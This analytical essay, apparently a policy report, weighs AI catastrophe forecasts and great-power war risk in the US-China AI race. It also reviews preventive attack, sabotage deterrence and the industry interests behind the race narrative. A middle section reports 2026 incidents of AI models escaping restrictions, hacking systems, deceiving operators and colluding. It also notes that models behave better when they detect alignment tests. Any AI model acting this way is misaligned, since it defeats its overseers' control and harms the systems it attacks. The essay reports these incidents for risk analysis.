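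That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, though not a conclusive one. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Short-term accuracy had no significant correlation with participants' views of long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide which group to believe about extinction.

### Arguments in steps

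Another way to estimate the risk is to divide the argument for catastrophe into steps, assign a probability to each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
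| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for all the steps gives about 5%. The first four steps alone give 13.5%, which matches the roughly 14% that Hadshar lists for Carlsmith beside the tournament results. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

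This method shows where people disagree, but small errors compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the result from 5% to 12%. The result also depends on whether the steps lead to disaster or to survival. If six things are each 80% likely, the probability of disaster is 26% when disaster requires all six, but 74% when survival does. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration took the second view, and began the summary of its position by noting that survival needs many things to go right.

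A table of steps could help the debate about hegemony by showing which steps a strategy would affect. If a leader with time to spare reduced the third probability from 40% to 20%, the total would halve. Competition might raise the second or third probability. Comparing dominance with restraint would require filling in the table once for each strategy.

### Personal statements

The estimates that reach the public most easily come from individuals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 50% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI risks. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

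Both men know the technology far better than most forecasters, and the head of a laboratory also sees models that the public doesn't. But readers can't tell from a single figure which outcome the speaker means, by what date, or what he expects governments to do. A company's leader presumably also allows for the company's own precautions, and he has a commercial interest in how the public sees the risk.

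### The comparison that the argument needs

A respondent who gives one overall probability of AI catastrophe, $m$, has mixed together the risk under dominance, $m_D$, and the risk under restraint, $m_R$:

$$m = q\,m_D + (1-q)\,m_R$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the respondent gives to a strategy of dominance. Suppose someone puts $q$ at 80% and $m$ at 5%. They might believe that the risk is 6% under dominance and 1% under restraint, which favors restraint. But 4% under dominance and 9% under restraint also give 5% overall, and they favor dominance. A larger sample or better forecasters can't recover the difference between the two risks from the total, so someone has to ask respondents for the risk under each strategy.

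Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% preferred slower progress while 38% preferred faster. But they told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the question didn't cover one country getting ahead.

The best recent figures also concern speed. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others about the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

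| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Anthropic's prediction of transformative AI by 2028 fits the rapid scenario, so an advocate of dominance who accepts that prediction has to use the higher probabilities of catastrophe. The panel itself expected slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this century.

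These numbers support restraint if it slows AI everywhere. If only America slows down, other countries may continue, and progress could remain rapid with a different country in the lead. Rapid progress might also coincide with other dangers, such as weak governments or tense relations between countries, so speed may not explain all of the difference between the columns.

Saeri and colleagues compared experts' risk estimates for a world without new precautions and for one where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risks. With those efforts, the average estimate for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%. The average for competitive dynamics, meaning harm from developers and states racing one another, fell from 17% to 7%. The experts therefore expected precautions to help a great deal, but they may have had different precautions in mind. The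 question also gave them no reason to consider which developer or state was ahead.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners a question closer to the debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. This suggests that most of them think America is accepting too much risk, but it doesn't show that they think pushing less would lower it. Someone who believed the probability was 20% with or without American leadership could give the same answer.

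#### An estimate that depends on the size of the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a rare estimate of how the risk changes with the size of a developer's lead. In early 2026 he put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. He thought the chance would be perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead and could use that time to be more careful. He expected the chance to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gave no figure and considered such a lead unlikely.

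These numbers are based on the argument that once AI can do AI research by itself, systems far more capable than people may follow quickly. Greenblatt doubts that present methods would keep those systems under control, because people would no longer understand much of what the systems did. The main hope is that AI will help researchers find better methods before then, and a lead gives them time.

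If Greenblatt is right, a long lead could reduce the risk considerably, as Anthropic's fourth premise implies. But the three-month lead he considers is one company's lead over all others, including American ones, and his 20% figure excludes any danger created by getting ahead. The lead also helps only if the company uses it to work on safety.

Greenblatt has other doubts about leads. AI companies protect their models so poorly that a capable adversary could steal them, which would end a lead immediately. When AI does the research, progress may also be so fast that even a large advantage in computing power gains little time. He thinks the United States and China could reach a verifiable agreement to slow down, and that talk of using AI to overpower authoritarian states encourages those states to race harder. His estimate supports a long lead over a short one, but it doesn't compare the safety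 of a lead with that of an agreement.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July and August 2026, several reports described AI models that had escaped their restrictions and acted against real computer systems. Besides OpenAI's swarm, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite incidents at Anthropic and one involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They conclude that AI has now shown it can hack without human help, deceive its operators and collude in secret, all of which safety researchers had expected in theory. Their survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI published its account, so the 33% median doesn't reflect that disclosure.

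The incidents are direct evidence for part of Carlsmith's fourth step, because AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them. They should also matter to the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who were unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but prepared to change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. How much anyone should revise their estimate depends on what they expected before the incidents.

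Suppose a person starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe, and thinks that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, which combines a prior probability with new evidence, the estimate should rise to 14%. If the person had put the second chance at 10% instead of 60%, the estimate should rise to 50%. The person can't tell from the incidents alone which of those two figures was reasonable.

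They also don't provide an accident rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many times companies ran comparable systems without trouble, and how many incidents nobody noticed or disclosed. Even a reliable rate of small incidents would not establish the last steps of the argument, because no one has observed how often a minor escape turns into a disaster.

Amodei tries to bridge that gap by extrapolating. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would count as a catastrophe under Saeri and colleagues' definition, but not for the forecasters who required mass death. Amodei is also warning about what a swarm could do, and he gives no probability that it will happen.

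In alignment tests, developers place a model in situations where it could deceive or disobey, and record how often it does. But models often detect that they are being tested, so good behavior there may not carry over to real use. A 3% rate of misconduct in invented situations also doesn't imply a 3% chance of catastrophe. The tests are more useful for comparing models or checking whether a fix works.

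The incidents are even weaker evidence for choosing between dominance and restraint. Failures occurred in both American and Chinese models, so neither country has solved the problem. Nobody can say which country's models fail more often without knowing how many systems each country ran and how openly its companies report failures.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, which nobody can test. They add that a government needs reasons citizens can reasonably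 accept before it restricts their freedom, and that contested guesses don't meet that standard. They recommend measures that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing mainly against restrictions on AI development, but their objection applies equally to arguments for dominance. If a guess about catastrophe can't justify making companies slow down, it also can't justify a national race that exposes everyone to the same danger. An advocate of dominance could still defend export controls on ordinary military grounds, which don't require an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

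Marco Grossi's paper *What are the odds?* (October 2025) criticizes estimating risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. It responds to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity might survive: AI progress stalls, governments stop it, powerful AI turns out to be aligned, or people catch and disable dangerous systems in time. A catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the others have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%.

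Grossi argues that, because of how these protections relate to one another, complete ignorance about them supports a higher figure than one might expect. He also distinguishes risk, where the possibilities and their odds are known, from uncertainty. Under uncertainty, people may not know what an action would lead to, and their list of possibilities may omit the most important one. Assigning a probability to each listed possibility solves neither problem. The same is true of the comparison of dominance and restraint, which may omit important outcomes beyond its four bad ones.

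The usual reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still makes a choice that implies an estimate. In the invented example with a break-even value of 10.6%, a government that chooses dominance acts as though the chance of catastrophe under dominance is below 10.6%, even if nobody writes that down. Stating a number at least lets critics challenge it. This reply is fair, but the choice shows only whether the implied estimate is above or below the threshold, and only if the government decides by comparing expected losses. It doesn't support a precise figure such as 15%, and some ways of choosing need no single probability.

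Amodei goes further in objecting to the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice. In November he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". On this view, an estimate such as his own 25% reflects what a person expects developers and governments to do, and should change when they do something else.

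A case for dominance that starts from a fixed probability of catastrophe is weak, because the risk would be the same with or without dominance. If the risk depends on choices, dominance can reduce it, but its advocates must explain why a leader would choose more carefully than countries bound by an agreement. They must also assume that China's conduct can change, since they assume that America's can.

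Greenblatt's estimates are a reason not to assume that the risk would be "very small", because he judged that even a careful company with a three-month lead would leave a 20% risk. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to improve alignment. In both accounts more time reduces the risk, and either a long lead or an agreement to go slower might provide that time.

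## Where the probabilities of great-power war come from

Great powers have fought each other many times, so researchers can count past cases, which they can't do for AI catastrophe. But the comparison formula requires $w_R - w_D$, the amount by which dominance lowers the chance of a great-power war. Published figures give only the overall chance, and they vary enormously depending on what counts as a great-power war.

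### From past wars to a forecast

The simplest method divides the number of past wars by the number of years. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983), counted 64 wars with a great power on each side between 1495 and 1975, which gives about 13% a year. Counting only the two world wars since 1900 gives 1.6% a year. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison of Harvard found 16 occasions in 500 years when a rising power threatened to displace a leading one, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war. That rate is often applied to America and China, but it depends on Allison's choice of cases, most of which predate nuclear weapons.

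Statistical models estimate the risk of huge wars from data on smaller ones. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. New wars began at random, about one every 1.9 years. The sizes of wars with more than roughly 7,000 deaths followed a power law, in which a war ten times as deadly was about 30% as common. If both patterns continue, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 40% over a century.

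Other figures come from surveys and forecasts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 strategists for *Global Foresight 2025*, and about 40% expected a world war among great powers within ten years. Like the 38% to 51% of AI researchers, that is a share of respondents, not a probability. In 2023, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a third world war by 2050 at around 20%. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

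The table converts these figures to annual chances, assuming that the chance stays the same every year.

| Estimate | What counts | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's count | A war between great powers with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 13% |
| World wars since 1900 | The two world wars | 1.6% |
| Metaculus | A war involving 30% of the world economy or half its population, with 10 million deaths | 0.8% |
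| Clauset's model | A war with about 16.6 million battle deaths or more | 0.5% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 0.05% |

The highest figure is about 260 times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects different periods and real disagreement, but the definition of a great-power war can by itself change the estimate substantially. Counting only the two world wars since 1900 implies a 33% chance of another such war in the next 25 years. Adding the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, and the Soviet-Japanese border war of 1939 raises the chance to 55% with the same period and method.

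The probability and the loss in the formula have to describe the same kind of war. A clash over Taiwan that killed 5,000 soldiers would count as a great-power war under Levy's definition but not under Metaculus's. Multiplying Levy's frequency by the losses of a world war greatly overstates the expected harm, whichever strategy the estimate is used to defend.

### A trend or a lucky streak

Great powers have not fought a major war against one another since the Korean War ended in 1953. If something has permanently changed, Levy's 13% is a poor guide to the present. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the decline of war is real, and credited trade, democracy and changing attitudes, among other causes. He granted that the decline could reverse.

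Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, disputed the trend in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which examined conflicts over the past 2,000 years. Because a few huge wars cause most of the deaths, the average death toll of past wars tends to understate the toll to expect from future ones. The largest wars are also so far apart that several decades without one are not unusual. Similarly, Clauset calculated from his model that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no steady decline in how readily states start conflicts and no sign that wars have become less likely to escalate.

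Some statistical evidence suggests a real change rather than luck. Clauset had concentrated on the largest wars, but Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård analyzed wars of all sizes in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) and found signs that wars became less deadly, most likely from about 1950. Clauset's result also shows only that the data can't establish a change, so one may still have occurred. Nuclear weapons are a reason to think it did, though they may have made great-power wars both rarer and far worse.

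A short calculation shows why the argument is hard to settle. If the annual chance of war is constant at $\lambda$, the chance of 73 years without a war is $e^{-73\lambda}$.

| Annual chance | Chance of 73 years of peace | Chance of war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 2% |
| 1% | 48% | 22% |
| 2% | 23% | 39% |
| 4% | 5% | 63% |

The years since 1953 are strong evidence only against annual rates above about 4%. Going back to 1900 adds two wars but hardly narrows the range. Two wars in 126 years are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with annual rates from 0.2% to 5.7%, which imply a 5% to 76% chance of war over the next 25 years.

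A change in the rate is even harder to detect. Suppose seeking dominance raised the annual chance of war from 1% to 1.5%. The risk over 25 years would rise from 22% to 31%, more than twice the increase that reversed the result in the invented example. Yet 73 years of peace would be quite likely at either rate, with a chance of 48% at the lower and 33% at the higher. There are also no historical cases to compare, because no country has held dominance in advanced AI and the Trump administration's open bid for it is too recent to show any effect on the risk of war. Estimates of the difference therefore have to come from reasoning about how each government would behave.

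### How a lead could prevent a war

A clear lead in AI would keep the peace, the argument goes, because governments rarely start wars they expect to lose. Wars sometimes start when both sides expect to win, and AI makes that mistake more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing measurements of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. A lead that nobody could doubt would remove some of this uncertainty. If Beijing expected to lose a war over Taiwan, for example, it would have less reason to start one.

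The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable, partly by bringing clarity. Her paper appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by experts in AI and security.

For a lead to deter a rival, though, the rival has to see the lead and believe that it matters in war, and a score on an AI benchmark shows neither. The rival must also expect to be safe if it stays peaceful. An American threat to defeat China if it attacks Taiwan, for example, gives Beijing a reason to hold back only if Beijing doesn't expect America to subjugate it anyway.

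### Why a rival might attack first

A bid for dominance puts that second condition at risk. A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to superintelligence. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which against a nuclear power means being able to prevent retaliation. If Beijing believes the same, it would see an American project as a threat to China's survival. It might then judge that a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman also quote a 2024 essay, equally available to Chinese planners, in which Amodei called for "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

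They see only three ways for America to race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing for it, and America would have less reason to race. America might hide its progress, which is unlikely to work given the electricity, buildings and supply chains involved. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race.

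That last possibility is a problem for the case for hegemony, whose fourth premise is that one side should get far ahead because a close race makes everyone careless. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a long lead might tempt the losing side to attack, so it could reduce the risk of AI catastrophe while increasing the risk of war.

Spying makes the problem worse. America loses its lead if China can steal American models, but making theft impossible takes away a peaceful way for China to catch up. The strictest security would also concentrate the work in a few places, which would then be easier to attack.

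Katzke and Futerman add that in one war game about an AI race, the players who were falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict. That is weak evidence, because players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war. Their argument also depends on superintelligence bringing a sudden and decisive military advantage, which they say advocates of racing assume but don't claim themselves. Someone who expects a more modest advantage can reject the conclusion, but then has to accept that winning the race is worth less.

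#### When an attack would pay

Let $p$ be the chance, as the rival sees it, that waiting leads to subjugation, and $e$ the chance that an attack would prevent it. If $L$ is the loss from subjugation and $K$ the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war, an attack pays when

$$p \times e \times L > K$$

These quantities correspond closely to the variables in a RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the study considers how large and fast the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the attacker thinks conflict is coming anyway.

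*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) helps to break down $p$. A rival would have to believe that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that America is on course to get one, and that America would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders give each of these an even chance of being true, given the ones before it. Then $p$ is 12.5%. Suppose also that an attack would have a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war as bad as subjugation. Attacking would be worthwhile only if $p$ were above one third, so China would wait. If its leaders became certain of all three, they would attack.

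Under these assumptions, Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the quality of American AI. An openly declared bid for dominance could make them surer of all three points. Patell and Guest suggest making them less sure of the last one by credibly promising not to use a lead to threaten other countries' survival. In the example, lowering Beijing's estimate of the chance of such a use from 50% to 20% would reduce $p$ to 5%.

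Such promises are hard to believe. A government that has gained overwhelming power may no longer care about a penalty that would have restrained it before. A new president may have different aims, and the same president's aims may change once domination becomes possible. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to China. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if China has realistic doubts about American capabilities and intentions, because a modest promise might then be enough to keep China from going to war.

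#### Reasons to expect no attack

Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and find it hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They also think attitudes could change quickly if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where the United States and China might fight.

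Another reason for doubt is that even an extremely capable AI might not win wars easily. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes the argument that rival armed forces would adapt, and that AI on the battlefield would face the obstacles that already make decisive victory difficult. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a cyberattack could reach. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to fear a decisive American advantage and less reason to attack. Americans also have less reason to fear a decisive Chinese advantage.

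The leader could also be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three ways a preventive war might begin. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but thought war more likely to start when a country tries to keep a monopoly on AGI than when its rival tries to prevent one.

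This matters for hegemony because a hegemon has to maintain its lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI spreads so easily that the only lasting way to win would be to disable the competitor permanently. Anthropic does not propose this and relies on measures such as export controls. But if those failed, the leader would have to accept losing its lead or consider force. In September 2026, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal") reported that an American expert had suggested striking Chinese data centers to prevent a breakthrough to superintelligence. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it was already at war.

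### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that no state would seek sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might first secretly degrade the project's training and, if that failed, bomb its data centers.

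Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation. To keep that situation stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough openness for each side to see what the other is building.

If they are right, an American attempt at complete control would provoke sabotage and might lead to war. Their theory leaves more room for a limited lead, and they want America to compete hard. But China would have to distinguish a limited lead from the start of a bid for monopoly, and the growing lead that Anthropic hopes for would make that difficult.

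Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that MAIM's threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that no obvious event would show when to strike. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a mistake could start a war. He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backward, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first.

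Mazarr's criticism is persuasive for bombing but weaker for secret cyberattacks, which cost less and are easier to deny. In the formula above, a low $K$ can make sabotage worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed. Sabotage might therefore be frequent and wars few, at least until one side mistook an attack on its data centers for the start of a larger one. In Root's game model, adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes relations between the two countries less stable.

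Patell and Guest note that experts disagree sharply about the likelihood of preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and the RAND study near the low end. That likelihood is only one part of $w_D$, and the amount of deterrence a lead would provide still has to be estimated.

### What China appears to want

Much of the argument assumes that China is also racing for a decisive advantage, in which case American restraint could leave Beijing able to start or threaten a war on its own terms. If China is not racing, an American sprint might create the danger it was meant to prevent.

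In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company aims for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) describes leading companies in both the United States and China as racing to achieve AGI. These are ambitious goals, but what the companies want doesn't establish the state's strategy, and a government can want to lead the world in AI without wanting complete control over its rivals.

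Chinese government policy puts more emphasis on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) likewise describes two governments that want global leadership but pursue it with "dramatically different strategies".

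Rendall and colleagues add that China shows neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mazarr reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts see the contest as gradual and do not see a moment of strategic disadvantage approaching.

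This evidence supports the view that Beijing is not now racing for a decisive advantage, but it has limits. Outsiders would not expect to see a well-hidden military program. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, which fits badly with a secret bid for monopoly but is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users. If a chip shortage is what keeps China from racing, its aims could change once it has more chips. An advocate of export controls could fairly say, in that case, that the controls are working.

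Evidence that China lacks interest in a decisive advantage makes both a Chinese bid for domination and a Chinese attack on America look less likely. Leaders who don't believe that AI will suddenly decide the balance of power have little reason to start a preventive war over it. American conduct could change that. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore see a lead held by private companies as a government's lead, whatever Washington says.

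### Whether dominance raises or lowers the risk

If AI's military benefits arrive gradually and each side can keep up well enough to defend itself, a moderate American lead could make war a little less likely by discouraging an attack on Taiwan. If the benefits arrive suddenly and Chinese leaders expect America to use them against China, an American attempt to gain a large lead probably makes war more likely. A Chinese victory would also be most dangerous in this second case, so advocates who assume that AI gives a decisive advantage when they describe the threat from China must assume the same when they estimate China's reaction.

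Nobody has established which of these worlds is the real one, and none of the surveys or forecasts of war included separate probabilities under dominance and restraint. Even the sign of $w_R - w_D$ is unknown, so an estimate should cover a range on both sides of zero. In the invented example, dominance's entire advantage over restraint was the 0.6 from the war row, so the two strategies would tie if that row were zero.

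## Who supplies the estimates and what they stand to gain

No survey or forecast gives separate risks for dominance and restraint, so governments rely on the judgement of people who know the technology, the military or China. Most of these people gain if others believe their estimates. Their estimates may still be right, but governments have good reason to ask for the evidence behind them.

The fullest account of American interests in the race with China is Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It draws on a paper its author wrote with colleagues including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who rejects the claim that China is racing. The investigation therefore argues for one side, though it grants that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns.

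### Contractors, the Pentagon and investors

The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang led Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Soon after the advertisement, he co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Alex Karp has argued that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Transformer puts Palantir's military contracts at up to $10 billion, the most the Army can spend over ten years under a 2025 agreement.

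The contracts show what the two companies stood to gain, but not that the warnings led to the sales, since the Pentagon might have bought the same software anyway. The claims themselves are easier to test. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Any such ratio depends on what counts as AI spending, and private investment suggests the opposite. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

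The Pentagon gains from the same warnings. Its request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended that the Pentagon increase its AI spending fivefold and work more closely with commercial suppliers. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of the people assessing the threat came from the industry that would supply the Pentagon.

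Investors can profit without selling anything to the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants. He then started a hedge fund, reportedly managing over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chip and data center companies.

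Aschenbrenner's fund is evidence that he believes his forecast, because he has staked his career on it. But the fund makes money if spending on AI rises, whichever country leads, and in the short run it can profit just from other investors coming to agree with him, so its returns can't show whether his claim about the free world is right.

Other investors use the China argument against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. It paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that, in its view, help China. Meta pays for a group that makes the same case in television advertisements.

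### OpenAI's warnings about China

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026 after a year-and-a-half investigation, according to Fortune (2026). When officials asked for his source, Altman said "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project, and an official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

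The same investigation describes a discussion inside OpenAI about playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another to raise money. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma in which every country had to pay because not paying would be dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed ideas at a high level. If Clark's description is accurate, OpenAI considered creating the race that governments now cite as a reason to hurry.

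Seven years after Altman's pitch, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a public submission for the administration's planned AI Action Plan. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and hoped that AI built on democratic principles would prevail over its "autocratic, authoritarian" rival. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission. OpenAI used the contest to support a long list of requests. It wanted relief from state AI laws and from copyright limits on training data, according to Meyer's *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (2025). It also urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek,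 a competitor's product, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025).

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for more electricity, reporting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 (OpenAI, 2025). Others can check those figures, and a shortage of power would plausibly slow American AI. The company's submission on copyright has no comparable figure for how much a stricter rule would shorten America's lead. OpenAI gives the same reason for every request but has not shown that it applies equally to each.

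Just Security compared submissions to the same consultation and found that, like OpenAI's, they commonly asked for new infrastructure, federal limits on state AI laws and clearer copyright rules, often alongside measures to stay ahead of China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

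### Officials and research funders

Many officials who weigh these claims have worked for the people who make them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President Vance worked for Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Altman and Karp personally.

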